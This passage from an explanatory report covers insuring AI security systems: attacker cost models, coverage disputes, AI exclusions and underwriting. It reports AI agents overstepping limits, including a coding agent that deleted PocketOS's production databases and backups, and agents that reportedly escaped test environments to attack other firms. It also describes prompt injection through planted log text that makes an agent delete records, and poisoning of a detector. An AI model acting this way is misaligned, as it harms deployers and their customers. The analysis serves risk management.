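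*On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) proves that, under other assumptions, an insured user invests more in protection. One of these assumptions is, in effect, that the insurer understands better than the user how the user's actions affect losses, and can design the contract accordingly. For a deployer with a triage agent, the practical question is whether the insurer can see the agent's permissions and check that someone reviews the alerts the agent closes.

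Data on ransomware cast doubt on Zhu's assumption that insurance reduces the attacker's gain. A study of 481 attacks, most of them reported to the Dutch police, found that insured victims who paid a ransom paid 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims who paid, according to GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims*. Insured victims were no more likely to pay. The Record describes the link as a correlation, so other differences between insured and uninsured companies may explain part of it. The study concerns what happens after an attack, so it doesn't establish that insured companies protect themselves less.

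If attackers know in advance who is insured, larger ransoms could also attract more attacks. In the threshold example, multiplying every possible prize by 2.8 raises the chance of an attack from 50% to 82% at the same 5% success rate.

### Unknown motives and many attackers

The estimated chance of an attack depends heavily on the prize the attacker has in mind, which nobody can observe. If an attack costs 10,000 dollars and has a 5% chance of success, the chance of an attack is zero when the largest possible prize is 200,000 dollars, 50% when it is 400,000, and 75% when it is 800,000. A spy or saboteur may attack even at a financial loss. Incident records provide only indirect evidence of motives, since the frameworks that security analysts use mostly organise observable behaviour, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out.

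One response is to plan for the worst plausible attacker. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a set of attacker types, including one that wants to do as much harm as possible. It measures risk by taking each type's best response to the defence and using the most damaging one. This could help a bank decide which powers an AI agent should never have. But an insurer that set every premium this way would charge far more than its average losses.

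Most firms also face more than one potential attacker. Suppose there are 40, each making at most one attempt, with the costs and prizes of the threshold example. At a 5% success rate, an average of 20 attack and one succeeds. If their prizes are independent, the firm has about a 2% chance of four or more successful attacks. If the prizes instead depend mainly on something all the attackers want, such as the firm's customer data, either all 40 attack or none do, with equal probability. The average is still one success, but the chance of four or more rises to about 7%. A firm that treated its attackers as independent would therefore underestimate its need for insurance against a bad year.

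### Attacks that move to other victims

A deterred attacker may choose another victim. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a year against either of two equally attractive firms, and succeeds 10% of the time. Each firm expects 0.05 successful attacks a year. If one firm improves its defence enough to halve the attacker's success rate there to 5%, the attacker always picks the other firm. The better-defended firm then expects no successful attacks and the other expects 0.10, so an insurer that covers both still expects 0.10. If the other firm then improves its defence to match, the total falls to 0.05, but the first firm's expected number rises from zero to 0.025.

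Camacho and colleagues do not count an attack on a rival as a loss, which is correct for the company that buys the controls. In their case study, the attackers always attack someone, so each attack that the company deters hits a rival instead. The model also keeps the rivals' defences fixed. An insurer could not add up such estimates for its customers, because each one assumes that the deterred attacks hit the others.

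Displacement is probably less complete in practice. Research at the University of Twente, reported by Computer Weekly, found that Dutch police operations disrupted about half of the ransomware groups they targeted. Groups that carried on usually attacked fewer and less prominent victims. However, a company that improves its email filter gives a criminal much less reason to cut back than a police operation does.

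### Testing the predictions

Rios Insua and colleagues, Camacho and colleagues, and Zhang and Zhu support their models with illustrative cases and numerical experiments. None of them uses records of how real attackers reacted to a new defence or an insurance policy. Murray and colleagues, whose models of AI-assisted cybercrime also rely on expert estimates, consider their results useful for relative and directional analysis, such as setting priorities. Attacker models can similarly help a deployer compare two sets of controls, as long as the ranking holds under different assumptions about the attacker, but they are a weak basis for setting an insurance premium.

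An insurer or a large vendor could test the central assumption by introducing a stronger filter for some customers before others and counting attempts on both groups. If attackers weigh costs against gains and can see the difference, attempts should fall among the customers with the stronger filter. If attempts also rose among the rest, that would suggest displacement. The count would have to include attempts that evade the filter, which could be estimated by thoroughly checking a random sample of accepted emails. Otherwise, a filter that missed more attacks would appear to have deterred them.

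## Which insurance policy pays after an attack on an AI system

A loss from an attack on an AI security system may be covered by several insurance policies or by none. Companies usually buy separate policies for cyber incidents, crime and claims by third parties. Each policy lists the events it covers, and insurers wrote most of those lists without considering attacks that fool AI models. How much the company using the system recovers depends on how closely the attack matches the policy's wording.

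### How an insurer tests a claim

An insurer first checks whether the event matches the trigger, which is the kind of event the policy covers, such as unauthorised access to a computer system. If it does, the insurer checks whether the event caused the loss directly enough. Crime policies often require a loss to result "directly" from a fraud, and the insurer may argue that an employee's mistake came between the fraud and the loss. The insurer then looks for exclusions, which remove losses that the policy would otherwise cover. Finally, it subtracts the retention and applies the limit, or a sublimit, which is a lower maximum for one kind of loss. In a US dispute, the policyholder generally has to prove that the loss matches the trigger, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

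| Policy | Typical trigger | What the insurer typically pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security breach, such as unauthorised access or ransomware | Investigation, recovery, lost income, ransom and legal costs |
| Crime | Theft of money or property, including some kinds of fraud | The stolen money |
| Technology errors and omissions | A customer's claim that a product or service failed | Legal defence and damages owed to the customer |
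| General liability | Injury to people or damage to physical property | Legal defence and damages owed to the victim |

Income lost to business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Technology errors and omissions insurance matters mainly to the vendor. It doesn't cover a deployer's own losses, but it may pay if the deployer wins a claim against the vendor.

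Which policy pays usually depends more on the legal form of the claim than on the technology behind it. According to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, the same AI system can lead to claims under different policies, depending on what the claimant alleges. A customer's lawsuit over a defective security product is a technology-errors claim, while a shareholder lawsuit over the resulting losses falls under directors and officers insurance, which covers managers accused of misconduct.

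### An evaded filter and a wire transfer

Suppose an attacker evades a company's AI phishing filter with an email that seems to come from a supplier, and an employee wires the attacker $800,000. The company would claim under its crime policy or the fraud section that many cyber policies contain. It usually doesn't have to prove that the filter failed, because the fraud triggers coverage.

The dispute is more likely to be about the kind of fraud. Insurers often distinguish computer fraud, in which a thief manipulates a system to obtain money, from social engineering, in which the thief persuades an employee to send it. They tend to set much lower limits for social engineering. For example, a fraudulent email might cause an 800,000 dollar loss at a company whose policy has a 50,000 dollar retention. If the loss counts as social engineering, with a sublimit of 250,000 dollars, the insurer pays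 250,000 and the company loses 550,000. If it counts as computer fraud, with a limit of 5 million dollars, the insurer pays 750,000 and the company loses only its retention.

US courts have reached different results on similar frauds. Medidata, a software company, wired about $4.8 million after receiving emails containing code that made them appear in its email system as messages from the company's president. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that this was computer fraud and that the loss was direct even though employees had taken part in the transfer. In 2016, another federal appeals court ruled against the oil company Apache, which had changed a supplier's bank details after a phone call and a fake email. That court considered the email incidental to the fraud.

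Neither case concerned an attack on a machine-learning model, but the Medidata ruling could help a company if an attacker evaded its email filter. The company could argue that the attacker manipulated a computer system as well as a person. The argument would be stronger if the email contained hidden content meant only for the filter, since no employee would have seen that content.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI threats with insurance products, describes uncertainty over whether AI-generated messages count as "direct" communications under crime policies. Some cyber insurers have responded by adding an endorsement, an amendment to the policy. According to Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), these endorsements confirm that payment instructions delivered through a deepfake, a synthetic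 imitation of a real person, can trigger fraud cover.

### A poisoned detector and a missed intrusion

In the factory example from the first section, the cyber policy had a retention of 1 million dollars and a limit of 5 million. Suppose attackers poison the data used to train the factory's intrusion detector. Months later, the detector fails to detect them as they install ransomware, which costs the factory 6 million dollars.

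This is the easiest of the three losses to fit into a cyber policy. The intruders broke into the network and ran ransomware, which clearly triggers the policy whether or not anyone can prove the poisoning. The insurer pays 5 million dollars. A claim against the vendor would be much harder to prove.

Poisoning can still complicate the cyber claim if it began before the policy started. Many cyber policies cover incidents that the policyholder discovers during the policy year, but some exclude incidents that began before a stated date. An insurer could argue that the incident began when the attacker first corrupted the data, which might have been a year before the ransomware attack.

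An endorsement meant to add AI cover could also reduce the payment. In Salangsang's example, a company with 5 million dollars of cyber insurance might receive only 500,000 for an AI claim because of a sublimit. If the insurer applied such a sublimit to the factory's ransomware loss, the factory would have 4.5 million dollars less cover for an intrusion missed by a poisoned detector than for an ordinary missed intrusion. The factory would need to check before the attack that the sublimit applies only to losses the policy did not already cover.

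### An agent that obeys planted text

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a server log, and a security agent that reads the log follows it and deletes a million customer records. The agent used its own account, which had permission to delete records. The attacker did not steal a password or log in to anything.

The crime policy is unlikely to pay because nobody took any money. The general liability policy is also unlikely to pay, since standard US forms do not treat electronic data as physical property. That leaves the cyber policy, but the insurer can argue that no unauthorised access took place, because anyone can write to a web server's log by visiting the site and the company gave the agent permission to delete records.

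The company can reply that it authorised the agent to act only for its own staff, so the attacker in effect used the agent's account without permission. This reply works better if the policy also covers unauthorised *use* of a system. Leung and colleagues give the question of whether prompt injection is unauthorised access as an example of cover that depends on contested wording.

Insurers and policyholders can both draw arguments from earlier rulings under New York law. Universal American, a health insurer, was insured against the "fraudulent entry" of data into its computer system. It lost more than $18 million to claims for medical services that nobody had provided. New York's highest court ruled in 2015 that the policy covered losses caused by people who broke into the system, but not by authorised users who submitted false information. Medidata's policy also covered fraudulent entry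 of data, and the court in that case found for Medidata even though nobody had hacked its email system. It did so because the attackers' code had changed how the system displayed their messages.

A planted instruction arrives as ordinary content through an open channel, like the false medical claims, but it also changes what the system does, like the Medidata code. The Medidata comparison seems better for an agent that deletes records, because the damage comes from the agent's changed behaviour rather than from someone believing the text. A court might still decide differently if the policy required "unauthorised access", which is narrower than fraudulent entry.

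A loss with no attacker fits a cyber policy even less well. Salangsang describes a coding agent that deleted the company PocketOS's production databases and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used an access token with too many permissions, and the newest surviving copy of the data was three months old. Some cyber policies cover income lost through accidental system failures, which could help whether or not an attacker caused the deletion. This cover may have a lower limit than cover for a security breach, or exclude some costs.

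The company may therefore have to prove that an attacker caused the deletion. It can do so only if it kept the text that the agent read, in a place where the agent could not delete it. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had broken its safety rules, but an agent's explanation is weak evidence after a prompt injection because the attacker may have manipulated it too.

### Exclude, cover or say nothing

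Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND examined policy forms that US insurers had filed with regulators, together with lawsuits, state laws and databases of AI incidents. They published their report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, in September 2026. They sort insurers into three groups (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). Some exclude AI losses, some offer affirmative AI cover, which expressly insures stated AI losses, and the largest group does neither. Policies from this last group may provide silent AI cover, meaning they might pay for an AI loss because nothing in them rules it out. One insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy.

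RAND identified the insurers that exclude AI by reading their filings, but inferred by elimination which insurers are silent on it. The filings came from the admitted market, where insurers submit their forms to state regulators, and RAND found no standalone AI policies among them. Leung and colleagues note that insurers sell several AI products in the less regulated surplus-lines market, where a policyholder may have less protection if the insurer goes bankrupt.

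Insurers have moved quickly to exclude AI losses. More than 60 US insurance groups have filed to adopt exclusions, though not all have put them into use, according to Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a press report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Neither figure measures how many policyholders have an exclusion in their policies.

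Most of this activity concerns liability insurance. Salangsang and Fenwick both describe cyber insurers as more willing to confirm that they cover AI-related attacks. That helps a deployer with its own losses. But if a security vendor's technology-errors policy excludes AI, the vendor may be unable to pay a deployer that wins a claim against it.

### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that insurers can adopt. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third applies to policies for injury or damage caused by a company's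 products or completed work, so it matters most to vendors. ISO forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions.

The definition of generative AI in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) covers machine-learning systems that are trained on data and can "create content or responses". A triage agent built on a language model clearly fits. A malware classifier that produces only a score probably doesn't, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

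These exclusions would make little difference to the three losses above, because general liability insurance would not normally pay for stolen money, ransomware or deleted data anyway. They matter when an attack causes physical harm. If a hijacked agent disconnected the server that controls a furnace and the furnace burned a worker, the insurer could refuse a claim it might otherwise have paid.

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. According to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse, the exclusion applies to claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI, from statements about AI, from alleged violations of AI laws, and from demands to investigate or respond to AI risks. Berkley defines AI as "any machine-based system" that draws inferences to meet an objective. That definition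 would include an ordinary malware classifier or spam filter.

Berkley's exclusion also lists the failure to detect AI content or communications from third parties, according to the trade magazine Rough Notes. Phishing filters need to detect such communications because criminals now write many phishing messages with AI. The exclusion also lists products and services that incorporate AI. For a company that sells only AI security systems, an errors and omissions policy with this exclusion would cover almost none of its likely mistakes.

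Small differences in an exclusion's wording determine whose use of AI triggers it. *AI and Policy Wordings* (DAC Beachcroft, 2026), a law firm's presentation, quotes an "absolute" exclusion that applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", which includes the attacker. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that applies only if the policyholder used generative AI. The table compares how the wordings would apply if read literally, assuming the policy would otherwise cover that kind of loss.

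| Exclusion | An attacker evades a malware classifier | An attacker hijacks a language-model agent | Only the attacker uses generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, generative AI | Probably not excluded | Excluded | Arguable, because the form does not specify whose AI |
| Generative AI used by the policyholder | Probably not excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Absolute, AI used by anyone | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

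The last column could become the most important if insurers extended absolute exclusions to cyber policies. The insurance broker Aon forecasts that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027. Under an absolute exclusion, a company hit by one of these attacks could lose its cover even if it used no AI itself.

Courts do not always read exclusions literally. US courts often take "arising out of" to require only a loose causal connection, but they tend to interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour. Phillips warns that a broad exclusion could let an insurer dispute a claim merely because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, expects "real confusion and uncertainty"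 from broad exclusions. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when clients consider policies worth buying.

### What affirmative policies add

Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, added an AI endorsement in March 2024. As Hinton describes it, the endorsement addresses AI-related failures of computer security and fraudulent transfer instructions, including deepfakes, so it fits the wire transfer well. It might also cover the hijacked agent if the insurer accepts that a prompt injection is a security failure and not just a faulty output, which the endorsement covers less broadly.

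AXA XL's endorsement, introduced in late 2024, fits poisoning better. It covers manipulated training data, infringement of rights to use training data, and violations of the EU's AI Act. Life Insurance International mentions the cost of cleaning up the data, which insurance for ransomware damage might not cover. But AXA XL designed the endorsement for companies that develop their own generative AI. A factory that buys its detector from a vendor would probably not qualify, and a vendor whose detector only classifies network traffic might not either.

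Other insurers, including Munich Re and the specialist firms Armilla and AIUC, cover a wider range of AI failures. These policies may suit a hijacked agent better than a cyber policy does, because they can pay for an agent's error even if there was no unauthorised access. Leung and colleagues think it more likely that cyber policies will remain the main cover for prompt injection and that AI policies will pay for the parts of the loss that cyber policies don't cover. A deployer with both might then have to wait while the two insurers argue over which pays first.

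Insurers drafting this cover have had few attacks on security systems to learn from. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in one database that RAND examined, 60% concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. In a separate database of 713 public incidents, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes. A policy written with these cases in mind may handle a copyright claim well but leave it unclear whether the insurer pays when an agent deletes a company's records.

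### How much silent cover is worth

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unfounded. They say several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover it silently, and they expect affirmative cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Kenneally (2026) concludes nearly the opposite in *Artificial Insurance*. After comparing policies, controls and measurement methods across 15 categories of AI risk, Kenneally finds that even the most relevant policies, cyber and technology liability, leave organisations exposed to significant AI-specific harm.

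Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of loss being considered. Abraham and Sharkey write about liability insurance, which often covers a broad category of harm, such as bodily injury, whatever the cause. Coverage for a deployer's own losses more often depends on a specific trigger, such as unauthorised access, which a new kind of attack can fail to meet. Their optimism therefore applies better to injuries a hijacked agent causes to a worker, as long as the policy has no AI exclusion, than to the deployer's loss of records the agent deletes.

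PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's claim that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent. AIUC sells affirmative AI insurance, so it benefits if companies distrust their existing policies, but its claim is consistent with RAND's finding that the silent group is the largest. RAND concludes that a silent policy may still provide cover but makes disputes more likely. A policy that pays only after two years in court may be little help to a company that needs money within days to restore its systems.

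Silent cover can also disappear without an obvious AI exclusion. Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow a definition or revise a basic form, leaving a policy that still appears neutral about AI. In the agent example, changing "unauthorised access or use" to "unauthorised access" could decide the claim.

### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. They marked a combination as affirmative if the insurer publicly claimed to cover the threat, silent if cover was unclear, and excluded if the insurer ruled it out. They found no public position for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they marked 243 (52.7%) as affirmative,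 127 (27.5%) as silent and 91 (19.7%) as excluded.

The rows most relevant to AI security systems contain the following numbers of products.

| Threat | Affirmative | Silent | Excluded | No position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, including bypassed identity checks | 9 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Poisoning of training data | 8 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Poisoning of data the model looks up | 6 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Prompt injection by a user | 5 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
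| Prompt injection through documents, emails or web pages | 5 | 3 | 2 | 16 |

Evasion and intellectual property infringement are tied for the most affirmative coverage positions of any threat. Prompt injection has fewer, so a deployer that moves from a classifier to an agent may have fewer policies to choose from as its possible losses grow.

Leung and colleagues call the 52.7% an upper bound on observable affirmative cover, and expect that coding from actual contracts would produce a much lower figure. The coders marked a threat as affirmative if a product page named it, even though the contract might contain conditions that the page left out. The matrix also contains no information on how often insurers receive or pay claims, so the 52.7% does not mean that they would pay about half of all claims.

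The choice of products also raises the share. Fourteen of the 26 are affirmative AI products, while standard cyber insurance from all the major insurers counts as one product. AIUC's liability policy and Coalition's AI endorsement account for 85 of the 243 affirmative positions. A list with more ordinary policies would give a lower percentage even if no insurer changed its cover.

The matrix probably undercounts exclusions as well. It counts ISO's exclusions against only three threats, because the coders included only threats that the wording directly captures, but it counts one Berkley exclusion against 39. If ISO's exclusions also applied to 39 threats, the affirmative share would fall to about 49%, and affirmative positions would no longer outnumber all the others combined.

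A threat that more products affirmatively cover is not necessarily more common. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion paper by some of the same researchers, compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products affirmatively covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three affirmatively covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public incident records can miss gradual failures like drift, so the comparison is better evidence that deepfake cover is lacking than that drift cover is unnecessary.

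Several threats in the matrix have no affirmative cover. One is data theft from an agent that combines three features: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. A triage agent needs the first two because it reads confidential logs that contain text from attackers. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three features before relying on insurance. For a triage agent, the practical choice is to block outside communication, though this would not stop planted text from making the agent delete records.

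### Rewriting policies for agents

In August 2026, Reuters reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies to account for autonomous agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies without direct human instruction. The incidents caused no reported damage, but they raised the question of whether an AI agent fits a policy's definition of an attacker.

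The Claims Journal version of the report gives the example of a company that lets a security agent into its network to fix weaknesses. The agent instead exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. This looks like a hack, but there is no hacker, and the agent may have had permission to enter the network. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance seller Armilla, thinks such losses are harder to fit into cyber policies than losses caused by a conventional attacker. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) likewise argues that losses caused by agents do not fit neatly into cyber, professional liability or product liability insurance.

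Most cyber insurers are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to the report. QBE's global head of cyber, Serene Davis, said losses remain covered if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That position helps the factory with the poisoned detector, where the incident was ransomware. Coverage for the hijacked agent is in doubt because the deletion may not count as a conventional cyber incident.

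Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many companies, and for costly decisions by an agent "acting as designed". The second exclusion could lead to disputes after a prompt injection. An insurer could claim that the agent worked as designed, because it is useful precisely because it can follow instructions in the text it reads. The deployer would argue that nobody designed the agent to follow an attacker's instructions.

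Insurers could settle much of this dispute by changing what triggers a payout. A policy could cover harm from any instruction given to an agent by someone the policyholder has not authorised to give it, whichever account the agent uses. This would cover the deleted customer records even if no password was stolen. It would not cover PocketOS, because no attacker was directing its agent, so a company worried about both risks would also need cover for an agent's own errors.

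## How insurers select customers and set a price

In the 2026 paper on insuring AI agents, Zhu drafts a clause that would help the company whose agent deleted its customer records. Under this clause, an insurer could not refuse a prompt-injection claim solely because nobody had broken into the network. An insurer that offers this clause needs to know what the agent can do and how easily an attacker could misdirect it. Insurers learn this through underwriting, in which they investigate an applicant, decide whether to cover it, and set a price and conditions.

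### From application to policy

Zhu would start with an inventory of the applicant's AI systems that records what each one is for, how many transactions it handles, how much it does without approval, and which other systems it can change. Some insurers already ask for this kind of information. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters ask applicants structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

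An applicant's answers can affect a later claim. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover through application questions as well as exclusions. If a deployer states that an analyst reviews every alert its agent closes, and later drops the review, the insurer may dispute a claim for a missed attack. Applicants can also give wrong answers in good faith. The Actuary's *Insights* reports that many respondents to an industry survey admitted that their companies did not understand generative AI risks. A company that buys a triage agent may not know which language model runs it, or when the vendor replaces that model.

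Zhu argues that the price should depend on the authority the customer gives an AI system, not just the customer's revenue, because authority affects how often losses occur and how severe they are. Zhu's scale of authority starts with assistants that only give advice, followed by tools that prepare actions for a person to approve, agents that act alone, teams of agents, and agents that control physical equipment.

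The price of insuring a security agent has to reflect what the agent protects as well as what it has the authority to do. Suppose a factory's triage agent has a 5% chance each year of obeying a planted instruction to do something harmful. If the worst it can do is lock accounts, at a cost of $40,000, this adds $2,000 to the expected annual loss. If it can disconnect production servers, at a cost of $2 million, this adds $100,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that planted text makes the agent close a genuine ransomware alert, at a cost of $12 million. That adds $120,000 whatever the agent's permissions, so the expected annual loss is $122,000 for the agent that can only lock accounts and $220,000 for the one that can disconnect servers. An insurer that looked only at authority would estimate the first at $2,000.

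The insurer then checks the controls that limit these losses, such as approval steps, minimal permissions, logs, ways to reverse an action, and defences against prompt injection. It can test some of them by hiring people to attack the system. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that data on AI risks is easier to get than data on nuclear risks was when nuclear power was new, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which sells AI insurance and tests AI agents.

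For losses that a test cannot reproduce, Zhu recommends a library of scenarios, such as a fraud carried out through an agent or an outage at a model provider. The insurer estimates the cost of each scenario from claims under similar policies. This works fairly well for an evaded email filter, because the victim loses money to the same kinds of fraud as other companies do. Those claims are much less useful for estimating how often attackers will evade the filter.

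Many of the customer's answers become conditions of the policy. In Zhu's sample wording, the insurer covers only listed AI systems with listed permissions. The customer must report changes that materially increase the risk, keep logs and records of model versions, and have a person confirm consequential actions. Zhu warns against wording so strict that an ordinary model update or a trivial lapse would void the cover.

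### A premium for the invented firm

The firm with the email filter expects 0.2 losses a year. Nine in ten cost $200,000, and the tenth costs $3.2 million. Suppose it wants a policy with a retention of $100,000 and a limit of $1 million above that, both applied to each loss. The insurer would pay $100,000 after a small loss and $1 million after a large one. Its expected payment per loss is

0.9 × $100,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $190,000,

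and its expected payment per year is 0.2 × $190,000 = $38,000.

The premium must also cover commissions, staff, reinsurance and profit. Insurers allow for these costs by setting a target loss ratio, the share of premiums they plan to spend on claims. With a target of 60%, the premium is

$38,000 / 0.60 ≈ $63,000.

The firm still bears an average of $62,000 a year in losses, so its total average cost is about $125,000, compared with $100,000 without insurance. It pays the extra $25,000 to make a bad year less damaging, but a large loss would still cost it $2.2 million, which might bankrupt it. A retention of $200,000 and a limit of $3 million would suit it better. The premium would rise to $100,000, but no single loss would cost the firm more than $200,000.

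The calculation assumes that 5% of attempts evade the filter. The table shows what happens to the original policy if the insurer charges $63,000 and the true rate is higher.

| True evasion rate | Losses per year | Insurer's average yearly payment | Share of the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | $38,000 | 60% |
| 8.3% | 0.33 | $63,000 | 100% |
| 15% | 0.6 | $114,000 | 180% |

If the evasion rate is above 8.3%, the insurer loses money even before paying its own expenses. Testing may not rule out a rate that high. If 10 of 200 test emails evade the filter, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 9%.

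The number of attempts and the share of evasions that cause a loss are uncertain too. With the ranges assumed earlier for all three inputs, the average frequency is almost twice the best guess, and a premium that allowed for this would be about $124,000. The firm might reasonably decide this is too much for a policy that leaves it exposed to a $2.2 million loss.

### Customers who know more than the insurer

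Adverse selection can push the price up further. Suppose half the applicants have filters with a 5% evasion rate, the other half have filters with a 15% rate, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. Its average payment per customer is $76,000, so it charges everyone about $127,000. Firms with good filters would pay $127,000 for cover that pays out an average of $38,000 a year, and many would leave. Once only firms with poor filters remain, the insurer has to raise the premium to $190,000.

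In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, businesses that used generative AI more often or had suffered severe failures showed higher demand for AI insurance. This suggests that riskier firms want more cover. They may need it more, but an insurer that charged everyone the same price would attract too many of them.

Moral hazard affects what the firm does after it buys the policy. Suppose a better filter costs $40,000 a year and halves the evasion rate. Without insurance, the filter would save the firm $50,000 a year in losses, so it would be worth buying. Under the original policy, $19,000 of that saving would go to the insurer, and the firm's remaining $31,000 would be less than the filter's price.

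The insurer can restore the firm's incentive to improve its filter by lowering the premium. At a 60% loss ratio, $19,000 less in claims allows the insurer to cut the premium by about $32,000. The firm then gains $63,000 a year from the new filter, more than it would have gained without insurance. To offer this discount, the insurer has to measure the improvement. If it sets premiums by revenue and industry alone, the firm gets no discount and keeps its old filter.

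A larger retention also helps. With a $200,000 retention and the same $1 million limit, the better filter would save the firm $40,000 a year in its own losses, exactly what the filter costs. But a retention does little for firms too small to bear one. The insurer could instead make the better filter a condition of cover, which doesn't require a precise estimate of how much the filter helps.

Conditions only work if the insurer can check them. A policy might require an analyst to approve each alert before an agent closes it, but an analyst with thousands of alerts may approve them all without reading them. The logs would show that the customer had met the condition, even though the approvals did little to reduce the risk. Instead of relying on the logs, the insurer could insert a few fake intrusions and count how many the analyst catches.

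### What a single test misses

An accurate test at the start of a policy can still lead to the wrong price, because attackers may change their methods during the year. Suppose the firm's filter has a 5% evasion rate for four months, until criminals find a method that raises it to 15%. If nobody notices, the insurer pays an average of about $89,000 over the year, well above the $63,000 premium. If a quarterly test reveals the problem at the end of the sixth month and the vendor fixes it at once, the average payment is about $51,000.

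The retest has to include new attack methods. Replaying the original emails would still give a result of 5%, just as tests with known prompt injections missed weaknesses that adaptive attackers found. An insurer therefore needs testers who also adapt, and a policy that requires the customer to act on the testers' findings.

Zhu's clause on reporting changes would not solve this problem, because it covers changes the customer makes, such as connecting an agent to new tools, but not improvements in criminals' methods. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, has a broader list of reasons to reassess an AI system, including a new model version, new permissions, a near miss and a change in the threat environment. Reassessing after every such change would be expensive for a security vendor that updates its model each week, so AIUC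 recommends retesting only the affected parts where possible.

### What AIUC-1 certifies

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, in 2025. The company plans to combine the standard with audits and with insurance priced according to how safe each agent is, according to Fortune (2025). The standard has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC accredits external auditors to check the controls, but runs the technical tests and issues the certificate itself.

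The tests cover prompt injection, data leaks, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement that outside experts test an agent's use of tools at least every three months. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor documents which tools the agent may use and how large its transactions can be, and testers try to make the agent exceed those limits.

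Such a test is useful for a security agent that can disconnect servers. It is less useful for finding missed attacks, because an agent that closes the wrong alert has not exceeded any limit. AIUC-1 also provides for tests of risks that the customer defines, so a deployer could ask its vendor to include a test in which planted text hides a real intrusion. A deployer should also ask which optional controls the vendor chose, because these include mechanisms that let a person intervene. The standard applies to agentic systems, so it probably does not cover an email filter that only classifies messages.

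In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out several conflicts of interest. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the certificate will cover. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC.

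That reply is strongest when AIUC insures the agent it has certified. The certificate gives less protection to a deployer that relies on it without buying the insurance. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It warns that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has configured the product well, and that reliance on a few testing methods could give many companies the same false confidence.

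No published evidence links AIUC-1 certification to fewer or smaller losses. The standard is new, and AI agents have almost no claims history. If uncertified agents caused 0.2 losses per customer a year and certified ones caused half as many, a study would need roughly 240 customers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Certification might not be the cause of that difference, because careful vendors may be more likely to seek it. For now, an insurer can treat the certificate as evidence that somebody tested the agent, but has no data for calculating a discount.

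### Berliner's criteria

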